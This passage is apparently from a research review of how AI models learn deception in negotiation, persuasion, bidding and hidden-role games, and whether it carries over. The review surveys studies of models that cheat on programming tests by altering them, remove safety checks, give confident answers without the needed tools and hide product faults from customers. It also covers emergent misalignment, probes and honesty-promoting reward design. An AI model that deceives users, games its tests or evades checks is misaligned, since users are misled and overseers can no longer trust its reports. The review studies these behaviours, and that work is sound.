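| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | 0.31 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | 0.29 | −0.36 |
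| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.72 |

Training for profit clearly lowered the honesty scores, but most of the profit probably came from harder bargaining. When both sides knew both values, and so couldn't mislead each other about them, the trained buyers still moved the price about two-thirds as far as they did with private information, and the trained sellers moved it slightly further.

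The CISPO seller's average price was even higher than the item's value to the buyer. A false belief about the seller's cost cannot explain this, because the frozen buyer knew what the item was worth to it and could always refuse. The buyer was making mistakes, and the seller learned to exploit them during training.

The honesty scores also seem to reflect the prices agents proposed, not just what they said. In one negotiation, a bag of salt cost the seller $4.52 and was worth $6.17 to the buyer. The original model, as seller, wrote a bland message about a fair price, asked for $5.50 and scored 2 for honesty. A trained seller wrote an equally bland message, asked for $7.00 and scored 0. Neither message mentioned the seller's cost. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the agents' offers changed more than their language. Asking for $7.00 is not a lie by Sobel's definition, so the judge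 seems to have treated hard bargaining as dishonesty here.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tried rewarding the CISPO buyer with its raw profits instead of ranking them. This halved the drop in honesty, from 0.36 to 0.18, but reduced the price shift only from 0.46 to 0.40. With GRPO, most of the drop in honesty remained.

They also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour, sellers became less honest and more negotiations failed. A fixed price of $2.10 would have completed every trade without anyone revealing or misstating anything, because rice always cost the seller at most that much and was always worth at least that much to the buyer. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply here because the two sides' possible values never overlapped. In one condition, self-play reduced the pair's combined gain from 90 to 83 per cent of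 what was available. Across the pairings with a jointly trained seller, the losses ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points when at least one side was uninformed.

### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then reinforced the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

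In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures come from different models. The large percentage increases are measured from low starting rates. The table matches each gain with the change in false content for the same model, using the second version of the training.

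| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model, in points above 50% | Messages with false content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six rows, but the increase can explain only part of the success. Llama's share of misleading sales pitches rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra misleading pitch won a contest it would otherwise have lost, those pitches would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained. By the same reasoning, extra disinformation could account for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained on social media. These limits would be higher if GPT-4o,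 which compared the messages with their sources, missed many false claims. In the sixth row, Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

Some of the false claims look more like errors than strategy. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which is unlikely to have attracted readers. Other false claims could help to sell a product. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not. Training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the original model's 56 per cent of the time.

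### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can learn from competition without changing its parameters. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models compete for contracts, study the results of a session and then rewrite their strategies.

One client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would need 21 days and the other would charge at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say and is instructed to consider whether they have promised to meet the requirements. No work follows, so the client never discovers a broken promise. The client resembles the credulous receiver in cheap-talk theory, and lying is an obvious way to win the contract.

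After one rewrite, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent when the instructions permitted deception, and GPT-5's rose from 6 to 48 per cent when the instructions did not mention deception. Both models had already lied in 94 per cent of sessions before the rewrite, and they lied in 98 per cent afterwards. Qwen's average number of false claims per session barely changed, from 3.88 to 3.82, although it spread them over more of its statements. The higher win rates therefore cannot be explained by the models starting to lie. The models may have learned to choose better lies or to write better proposals, but we cannot tell which from these counts.

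Ying and colleagues also told some agents to evolve honest strategies. In a smaller test, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid under this instruction but still made more than five false claims per session. Strategies evolved with encouragement to deceive worked better in nine new bidding scenarios, where Qwen won every bid with them and 67 per cent with strategies evolved under honesty guidance. It is unsurprising that deception helps if neither bidder can meet the client's terms and the client cannot check.

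GPT-4o played the client and also counted the lies. Using one model for both roles could have distorted the results, but it agreed with human experts on 96 per cent of hiring decisions in a sample of 50 sessions, and agreed closely with them on which statements were deceptive.

### When winning is too vague a reward

Training a model on wins and losses may not teach it to deceive, even in a game that rewards deception. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained models on six games with hidden roles or hidden knowledge. The model being trained played different roles against fixed opponents and received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

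The models learned little from this reward. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, it ended close to where it started. It rose from 0.23 to 0.39 in Avalon, and Secret Hitler had the highest average, at 0.61. A player may argue well and lose because of someone else's mistake, or argue badly and win, so the final result gives little information about which statements helped.

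The same reward worked much better for Avalon's Assassin, the spy whose success depends heavily on guessing who Merlin is. The trained Assassin said less during the game and guessed Merlin's identity more accurately, so it improved more by reading the other players than by misleading them.

Models learned misdirection when they were rewarded for it directly. Zhang and colleagues trained models to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives. The reward depended on whether the other players voted for an innocent player the Minion had chosen. The success rate rose by 28.7 per cent for DeepSeek-7B and 11.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2 to 6 per cent for three other models. The score came from the votes, so the result does not rely on a model to judge what counts as deception.

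Detailed rewards also helped the villagers, who usually benefit when the truth comes out. Zhang and colleagues rewarded them for identifying hidden roles and for persuading others to vote against wolves. In six-player Werewolf, the villagers' win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100. Villagers can also lie to set a trap or protect a seer, but the experiment did not measure how often they did.

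## Tests of whether learned deception appears elsewhere

A model that has learned to lie at Werewolf may or may not lie to a customer who asks which suitcase to buy. To find out, researchers have to test the model on a task outside the game and compare it with a copy that did not have the same training. Any difference the training caused is carry-over. One recent experiment did this with models trained on hidden-role games. The other evidence comes from different kinds of dishonest training and from measurements of models' internal activity.

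### Three things that could carry over

A model that has learned to say "heads" for one in three tails in the coin game with the fine may have become better at misleading others. Researchers can test this by putting the model in a new game that also rewards deception and seeing whether it does better than it did before training on the coin game. The opponents should also be new, because a model can learn the weaknesses of the ones it trained against, as the grocery sellers did. A higher win rate alone doesn't show that the model has become better at deception, since it may only have become better at voting or at following the rules.

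The model may instead have become more willing to mislead. To test this, researchers need a situation in which it knows a fact, could report it honestly and has no instruction to deceive. For example, a user who isn't playing any game might ask how a coin landed. Researchers would then measure how often the model misleads the user, rather than how convincingly, because skill and willingness don't always go together. A good poker player, for instance, may never lie away from the table.

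Training may have had a broader effect, changing what kind of agent the model presents itself as. A model that answers everything in the character of a dishonest assistant should also change in ways unrelated to coins. It might give reckless medical advice or say that machines should rule people. Researchers look for this by asking open-ended questions about unrelated subjects, and can check whether the change fades when the model isn't speaking as an assistant.

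All of these tests need a comparison model that had similar training without the reward for deception, because any further training can change how honest a model is.

### Models trained on hidden-role games

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on three of SocialGym's hidden-role games (Werewolf, Undercover and Insider) and tested them on three others. In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two have a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". In Insider, one player secretly knows the word that the others are trying to guess.

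The models first imitated stronger models' play in 292 games that those models won. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on whether their side won. The model being trained took one seat, frozen copies of it played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The model played for the majority in some games and the hidden side in others. The table gives win rates for the 4-billion-parameter version, which controlled a whole team in the tests.

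| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three training games, against Gemma | 33.3% | 56.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% |
| Three new games, against Gemma | 38.6% | 39.7% | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| Majority side in all six, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority side in all six, against a new opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Hidden side in all six, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
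| Hidden side in all six, against a new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

Some of what the model learned carried over to new games, but the 54.4 per cent is a favourable figure because He and colleagues chose the stopping point at which the model did best on those games. When they repeated the run, the model reached 38.1 per cent after the same number of updates, slightly below the model trained only by imitation. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8 per cent after 240 updates.

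The last two rows are the most relevant to deception. Reinforcement learning raised the hidden side's win rate against Gemma from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had not played against in training, the rate stayed at exactly 37.5 per cent. The majority side, which wins by sharing information and coordinating votes, improved by about 16 points against both opponents. He and colleagues conclude that the deception the model learned was adapted to Gemma. Each figure is based on 360 games, so chance could hide a gain of a few points against Qwen, but not one as large as the 22.5-point gain against Gemma.

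Even the hidden side's success against Gemma in new games came partly from more frequent sabotage and better word guessing, rather than from misleading other players. In The Resistance, the model's spies sabotaged missions 64 per cent of the time after imitation. After 180 updates they did so 98 per cent of the time and won 52 of 60 games. Always sabotaging shared missions had exposed spies in the earlier SocialGym tests, so it probably worked here because of how Gemma plays. In Chameleon, a hidden player who is caught can still win by guessing the other players' secret word, and the trained model became better at this.

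The model also changed how it deceived. Another language model labelled each speech, knowing every player's role but not which version of the model was speaking. Hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 22 per cent of speeches after imitation, 34 per cent after 180 updates and 40 per cent after 240. Statements of fact they knew to be false fell from 13 to 8 and then 7 per cent. Players can check a claim about a vote against the game record, but they can't easily disprove "I find Robert suspicious". The figures for false statements exclude Undercover, however, where hidden players described the majority's word as if it were their own in half of their speeches after 180 updates.

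#### From lying to leaving things out

To test willingness to deceive outside games, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide something. In one, the assistant is selling a product with a faulty zipper. The table shows how the same model responded in 290 of these conversations.

| Response | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
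|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Conceals or evades | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| States a falsehood | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

After the imitation stage, reinforcement learning reduced the model's false statements, but the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. The model replaced falsehoods with omissions, much as it had replaced refutable claims with accusations in the games. By Sobel's definition, an assistant that avoids mentioning a faulty zipper deceives a customer who would have believed the truth. The model therefore deceived customers about as often as before, but in a way that is harder to catch and that a count of false statements alone would miss.

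This is evidence that a style of deception can carry over, but not that willingness to deceive increased. It is also unclear which part of the training caused the shift. The same model learned to play both villagers and wolves, and the two roles could have pushed its honesty in opposite directions. Training one copy only as a villager and another only as a wolf would separate the effects of the two roles. Training a third copy on a game with no secrets would show how much of the shift comes from reinforcement learning in general.

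GPT-6-Luna both played the customer and judged the answers, so the rates can help compare versions of this model but not compare it with others. Evasion is also common in models without such training. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), Milkowski and Weninger found that language models playing a text version of the hidden-role game Among Us deceived mostly by equivocating and seldom by outright lying.

Other game-training projects provide less evidence about deception. SPIRAL trains models by self-play on two-player games including Kuhn poker, and MARSHAL uses both cooperative and competitive games. According to He and colleagues, both improved models' reasoning, and MARSHAL also improved their play in new games. SPIRAL is especially relevant because the second player in Kuhn poker must bluff to play optimally. But better reasoning could come from practice with probabilities, and it doesn't show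 whether a model has become less honest.

Skill at deception may also grow without any training in deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play 2,054 games of *Among Us*, each with two impostors trying to kill five crewmates without being caught. Models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks were much better impostors than the others, but only about as good as the others at detecting impostors. Those models were also among the most advanced of their time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

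### When narrow training changes the whole assistant

Training on insecure code led to much broader carry-over. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies that contained insecure code and never mentioned the security flaws. A user would normally assume such code was sound, so the replies were deceptive by Sobel's definition even though they stated nothing false.

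The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The trained model was also more likely to deceive. Betley and colleagues call this spread of bad behaviour beyond coding emergent misalignment. With the newer GPT-4.1, about 50 per cent of answers were misaligned.

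Betley and colleagues then varied the training to find the cause. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code when users had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but did not become broadly hostile. Since the code was the same whether or not users had asked for the flaws, the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The researchers suggest that it depends on the intentions that the training examples imply.

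Another test gave results consistent with training changing the kind of agent the model presents itself as. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. After training on insecure code, these models gave misaligned answers 58 per cent of the time when the conversation format cast them as an assistant, but only 6 per cent when it cast them as a second user. After training on secure code, the figures were 3 and 2 per cent. The gap for insecure code may partly reflect how closely each format resembled the training examples, because questions that looked more like the training data also drew more misaligned answers in other experiments.

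#### Lying under pressure

Harmful answers are not necessarily dishonest, so *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used tests aimed more directly at deception. One was MASK, which asks a model plainly what it believes, then gives it a reason to say something else. For example, the model may have to answer customers about a product under investigation for harmful substances. The test counts an answer as dishonest if it contradicts what the model said when asked plainly.

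Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on wrong solutions to maths problems. On MASK's questions about providing facts, it scored 34.3 for honesty, compared with 56.9 for a copy trained on correct solutions. Training on mistaken medical advice had a similar effect, with a score of 38.0 compared with 55.1 for a copy trained on correct advice. The comparison copies are useful because they were trained on the same kind of task and differed in whether the answers were right. But training on wrong maths did not reduce honesty on MASK's disinformation questions.

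The researchers also mixed misleading medical answers into ordinary training data to see how few would make a model less honest. For Qwen2.5-7B, a mixture with 1 per cent misleading answers reduced the honesty score on the same set of MASK questions by 25 per cent compared with the original model, and by more than 30 per cent compared with a copy trained only on the ordinary data. These falls are relative, so a 25 per cent fall would take a score of 60 to 45. The same mixture reduced Llama's honesty score by only 8 per cent.

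A second test, DeceptionBench, gave weaker results. It checks whether a model reaches an honest conclusion in its reasoning and then contradicts it in its final answer. With 2 per cent bad data, Qwen deceived 22.8 per cent of the time, against 18.9 per cent for the copy trained on clean data. The percentages imply about 180 questions, so the difference is about seven answers. Llama deceived slightly less often with 5 or 20 per cent bad data than with none, and showed a clear increase only at 30 per cent. The 1 per cent result is therefore a warning about one model on one set of questions and does not establish a general threshold.

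Hu and colleagues also trained Llama on therapy conversations that simulated users had rated highly. This resembles the training on user feedback that taught models to lie about bookings, but the tests covered situations other than therapy. The trained model deceived in 27.9 per cent of DeceptionBench cases when every user was benign, 30.5 per cent when a tenth of users had biased or unhealthy views, 28.8 per cent when a fifth did, and 36.5 per cent when all did. The increase at a tenth is too small to mean much, but the rise when half or more of the users had such views is more convincing.

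#### Cheating on programming tests

Models can also learn to cheat for reward on ordinary programming tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, trained on the same tasks with different graders. One copy's grader did not detect when the model altered the tests for its code, and by the end of training this copy was trying to cheat about 80 per cent of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never tried. Because only the grader differed, the comparison is a fairly clean test of how learning to cheat affects a model's behaviour in other settings.

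The cheating copy and the honest copy both scored 0 per cent on the main test of broad misalignment. But when a question required a tool that the model didn't have, the cheating copy was more likely to give a confident answer anyway. It did this more often as training went on, while the honest copy did it less often. The cheating copy was also more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of an assigned goal. It did not become more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended. Its dishonesty spread mainly to situations where it could again appear to complete a task by evading a check.

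The researchers also trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of cheating. The model also scored 0 per cent on the main test, but all three narrower problems became more common. A pattern of internal activity that they had linked to a "toxic persona" became stronger, which they suggest could be an early warning. It is unknown whether this would eventually have led to broadly harmful answers.

A version of GPT-4o without the usual safety training gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time before any further training, mostly in a few areas such as self-harm. Training it on examples of cheating raised the rate as much as threefold, but mainly in those same areas, and training on some harmless human-written data had the same effect. An increase in bad behaviour after training on dishonest examples can therefore come from weakening earlier safeguards, without the model developing a dishonest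 character.

More recent experiments found wider effects from cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports averages over four or five reinforcement learning runs in each setting, using an open environment built to encourage cheating. Misalignment increased when the model learned to cheat, and training in an environment without the loopholes reduced it. The tests, including one for interfering with a monitor, covered different behaviour from the open questions on which OpenAI's models scored zero.

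### Evidence from inside the models

If deceiving in a game and deceiving a user involve the same internal activity, training one could plausibly strengthen the other. Researchers can look for this overlap with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input while the model processes text.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on examples of honest and dishonest behaviour from outside Among Us, then applied them to the model Phi-4 as it played the game. Probes are usually measured by the chance that they rank a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The results were 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. Phi-4's internal activity when it deceives as an impostor therefore has something in common with its activity on the dishonest examples from outside the game.

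The near-perfect score for deception probably overstates the overlap. Almost all the deceptive turns came from impostors, whose instructions tell them their role, so the probe may partly detect that role rather than deception. Phi-4 also had no training on the game. Shared activity could allow deception to carry over, but does not show that it did.

Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that using activation steering to make Llama-3.3-70B more honest when it played impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49 per cent to 95 per cent with one method and 80 per cent with another. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had earlier tried adjusting the same model in a different way, using features that seemed to represent honesty and deception, but the impostors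 either carried on as before or began to hallucinate.

Honesty training can also carry over. Casey and colleagues reduced deception in Four Bridges with activation steering and with a form of honesty training. Other researchers had developed both methods for situations where models report on themselves. The training is more relevant here because the model had to apply what it had learned in a new setting. The two methods led to similar rates of deception, but the other players sometimes doubted the trained model's short warnings and believed the steered model's longer ones more often.

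#### Saying something false without believing it

A model that lies in a game might lose track of the truth, or it might still represent the truth and say something else. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this by rewarding a small model for bluffing about logic problems. The model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. It got a guaranteed reward for saying "yes", but a reward for "no" only if it gave a valid supporting answer. When the average reward for "no" was too low, the model learned to say "yes" to nearly everything.

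Before this training, the researchers fitted a probe that separated problems whose correct answer was "yes" from those whose correct answer was "no". When they applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff, it still ranked the two kinds of problem correctly 92 to 99 per cent of the time. The models still distinguished the two kinds, which justifies calling their answers bluffs rather than mistakes.

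But the probe would have worked poorly as a lie detector, because training had shifted its scores. At the original cutoff, it classified 55 to 98 per cent of the "no" problems as "yes", matching the models' false answers. A developer who fits a probe before training and never readjusts it could miss most of the bluffs.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked a similar question about characters. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who accepted some claims now known to be false. They then used probes to see whether those claims had moved towards the region where the model represents true statements. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

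They also had the model assert a false claim, challenged it to see whether it would stand by the claim, and asked questions to see whether it would reason from the claim. The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B. "Character training" is a longer procedure that teaches a character's voice, worldview and self-description. The last row is for a model that became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

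| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of a historical role | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model can play a part fluently while its representation of the facts barely changes. After training on examples of a historical role, the model gave the character's identity as its own 98 per cent of the time, but it usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking in character. Training on bad medical advice changed the model's representation of the facts much more, and the difference remained when a character model received the same amount of training.

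The comparison is limited because the rows test different false claims. The shift of 0.28 applies to statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. Neutral falsehoods showed almost no shift. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement seems rather than to whether the model treats it as true.

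Even if a model playing a wolf keeps an accurate view of the facts, its deception could carry over to other settings, because lying also requires an accurate view of the facts. A model could correctly represent that the zipper is faulty and still have become more likely to hide the fault. These probes can distinguish lying from confusion, but measuring how likely a model is to deceive still requires tests of behaviour such as AI-LieDar.

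### Why some training spreads further

Training on insecure code changed models far more broadly than training on hidden-role games did. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this, and most of those factors varied together.

#### Permission

Werewolf players have all agreed that lying is allowed, while a programmer who hides security flaws betrays the user. If models learn a character from what their training examples imply about the speaker, a permitted lie should do less damage. The best evidence for this comes from the models trained on insecure code that users had requested. *Shallow Beliefs* also supports this, since telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable (inoculation prompting) reduced the spread.

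Neither result establishes whether deception learned in games carries over to other settings. A user who asks for insecure code and gets it isn't deceived, whereas a villager who agrees to play Werewolf still ends up with a false belief. OpenAI's cheating models scored 0 per cent on the main test, so breaking a rule does not always change a model broadly. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same false statements, presented to one as moves in a game and to the other as answers to real customers.

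#### What the examples contain

Training data can cause emergent misalignment without containing false statements. Betley and colleagues also produced it by training GPT-4o on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to be evil. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but made no claims. The effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Lists from a model without those instructions caused almost no misalignment.

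False statements are not sufficient either. A wrong answer to a maths problem may teach a model bad mathematics without teaching it anything about deceiving people. Hu and colleagues' MASK results suggest that wrong answers can also teach deception, but their DeceptionBench results are inconsistent. The source of the errors may matter too. In OpenAI's experiments with wrong answers written by people instead of by a model, safety-trained GPT-4o became misaligned only when its answers had also become largely incoherent.

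The learning method is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI's two cheating models changed in similar ways, though one was trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. One might have expected imitation to spread bad behaviour more, because it forces a model to reproduce examples it would never have written. In He and colleagues' experiment, imitating winning players made the model more truthful on AI-LieDar, but it also halved the length of the model's replies, which may have left less room for invented reassurance.

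#### How long the secret lasts

Hiding a role through several rounds of Werewolf requires a player to keep its story consistent and respond to suspicion. This is closer to human deception than a single wrong answer is, so it might be more likely to create a lasting habit. The present evidence doesn't support this, since training on insecure code had the broader effects without any sustained concealment. But the two experiments used different models, data and tests. Researchers could test the idea more directly by varying the number of rounds in one game while keeping the number of rewarded lies the same.

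#### Size and ability

Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker recent models, and much more in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. If deception learned in games behaves the same way, experiments on small models will understate the risk. But size alone does not predict the effect. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, a model with 8 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 10 per cent of the time after training, compared with 12.6 per cent for one with 14 billion and 6 per cent for one with 70 billion, though these models came from different families.

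The AI-LieDar results come from a model with only 4 billion parameters. A larger model might better recognise that deception is part of the game, and so keep what it learns there separate from other settings. But it might also better notice that a customer, like a villager, can't check what the model leaves out.

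## Changing the rules so that honest play is optimal

A model that never learns to deceive in training has no habit of deception to carry over to other settings. Designers can sometimes prevent that learning by changing what an environment rewards, what the players can find out, or how training uses the score. Each method needs something the designer may lack, most often a reliable way to learn the truth afterwards.

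### Shared payoffs and honest forecasts

The simplest change is to give the sender the receiver's payoff. In the coin game with the fine, the hider lies because saying "heads" earns 1. If the hider instead earned 1 whenever the guesser was right, and the guesser believed the reports, telling the truth would be optimal.

Giving both players the same interests can still fail to make honesty optimal if sending some messages lowers the sender's payoff. Sobel gives an example in which both players want the same decision, but sending one of the two messages lowers the sender's payoff by 0.1. Honest reporting is an equilibrium because a wrong decision would lower it by 1. If the penalty for the message were greater than 1, the sender would never use it. A reward that deducts points whenever a model reports a failure can therefore discourage honest reports, even if the rest of the reward matches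 the user's interests.

A designer who cannot align the players' interests may be able to reward accuracy. A proper scoring rule, for example, gives forecasters their best average score when they state the probability they actually believe. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies such rules to language models that state their confidence in an answer.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent. A naive scheme pays whatever probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score instead charges a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it rains and *q*² if it doesn't, where *q* is the stated probability of rain. The average penalty is

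0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)²,

which is lowest at *q* = 0.7.

| Stated chance of rain | Average pay, naive scheme | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Under the naive scheme, the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. *SanSi* (2026) points out that rewarding a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same flaw, because the model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on one option. Subtracting the model's probability for its answer from this reward corrects the flaw and, on average, moves the model in the direction that reduces the Brier score.

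Developers usually want correct answers as well as honest confidence, so some add together a reward for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports a proof that this encourages both for a particular class of scoring rules. The choice of rule matters. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If the reward is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty, giving that answer with 50 per cent confidence earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, while an absurd answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the penalty is instead the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the best answer earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average and the absurd one still earns 0. Both rules reward honest confidence, but under the logarithmic rule the model scores higher by being wrong on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence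 calibration* (2026) found that models also gamed confidence rewards on practical datasets.

Scoring rules also assume that the forecaster doesn't care what the listener does with the forecast. If the forecaster in the example also earned 0.1*q* from a client who likes to hear about rain, the best statement would be 75 per cent. Multiplying the Brier penalty by ten would reduce the exaggeration to half a percentage point. No scoring rule can be applied unless someone finds out whether it rained.

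### Moving the strategy into the rules

Mechanism design starts from a desired result and looks for rules that produce it. According to its best-known theorem, the revelation principle, a designer can reproduce the equilibrium result of any set of rules by having players state their private information directly, under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), citing Roger Myerson's 1979 work, calls truthfulness "free" in this sense.

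The proof gives a step-by-step method, which an auction can illustrate. Two people bid for a painting, and each one's value for it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half their value, so someone with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4, wins 80 per cent of the time and makes an average profit of 0.32.

Now suppose the auctioneer asks for the values themselves, halves them and treats the results as bids. Someone with a value of 0.8 who states *t* wins with probability *t* and pays *t*/2, for an average profit of *t*(0.8 − *t*/2). Because the auctioneer now does the shading, the bidder earns the most by stating the true value, *t* = 0.8, which again gives an average profit of 0.32.

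A second-price auction gives the same average profit without anyone bidding half their value. The higher bidder wins but pays the other person's bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 but bids 0.9 wins extra auctions only when the rival bids between 0.8 and 0.9, and loses money on each of them. Bidding 0.7 means losing some auctions that would have been profitable. Honest bidding is therefore optimal whatever the rival bids.

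The general recipe is more fragile. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, lists four things it needs: the original equilibrium, knowledge of the players' payoffs and likely information, a trusted party to run the rules, and a way for players to communicate everything relevant. If the rival's value in the painting auction never exceeded 0.5, halving would be the wrong adjustment. A bidder with a value of 0.8 could state 0.5, win every time, and make 0.55, compared with 0.4 for stating 0.8. The second-price auction avoids this problem but still needs a trustworthy auctioneer, because a dishonest one could see the bid of 0.8 and invent a rival bid of 0.79.

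Honesty may also be only one of several equilibria. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves that a designer who relies on the principle in every environment must assume that the players will settle on the equilibrium the designer likes best. In one example, two players each report a private fact, and each loses 1 if exactly one of them lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are equilibria, and copies of a model in self-play could settle on either.

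A designer can sometimes eliminate the bad equilibrium by adding a third message. This message earns more than any lie, but once nobody lies, it earns less than the truth. Whitmeyer also shows that payments can make honesty the only equilibrium, at an arbitrarily small cost to the designer. The result assumes that players' information is independent, that each player cares only about their own information, and that payments add to players' other gains. The last condition is easier to meet in training than in a market, because the designer chooses the reward.

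When a program acts for someone, being honest with it is optimal only if the program makes the best use of what it is told. Dube considers a bidding agent whose safety rule caps its bid at 40 per cent of the value its owner states, although the best bid is 50 per cent of the true value. The owner can restore the best bid by overstating the value by a quarter. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers and found that, with every model, honest instructions earned less profit than was possible.

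Applying the revelation principle to poker produces something few people would call honest play. In the one-bet game, the bettor could tell a machine their hand, and the machine could bet every winning hand and a third of the losing ones. The bettor would have no reason to lie to the machine, but the caller would face as many bluffs as before.

### Audits nobody wants to carry out

Suppose a false report gains the sender *B*, brings a penalty of *P* if an audit catches it, and has no other consequences for them. An honest report in the same situation gains nothing. If the receiver audits with probability *a*, lying gains *B* − *aP* on average, so honesty is the better choice once *a* exceeds *B*/*P*. With *B* = 1 and *P* = 5, the threshold is 20 per cent. If audits catch only half of the lies they examine, the threshold rises to 40 per cent.

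But if the threat of an audit makes every report honest, each audit costs money and finds nothing. A receiver who decides case by case whether to audit will then stop, and lying will again be the better strategy. This is why the coin game with the fine has no honest equilibrium.

Raising the fine doesn't change how often the hider lies in the coin game, because that depends on what the guesser pays to look. If the fine rises from 3 to 5, the guesser looks less often, one time in five instead of one in three.

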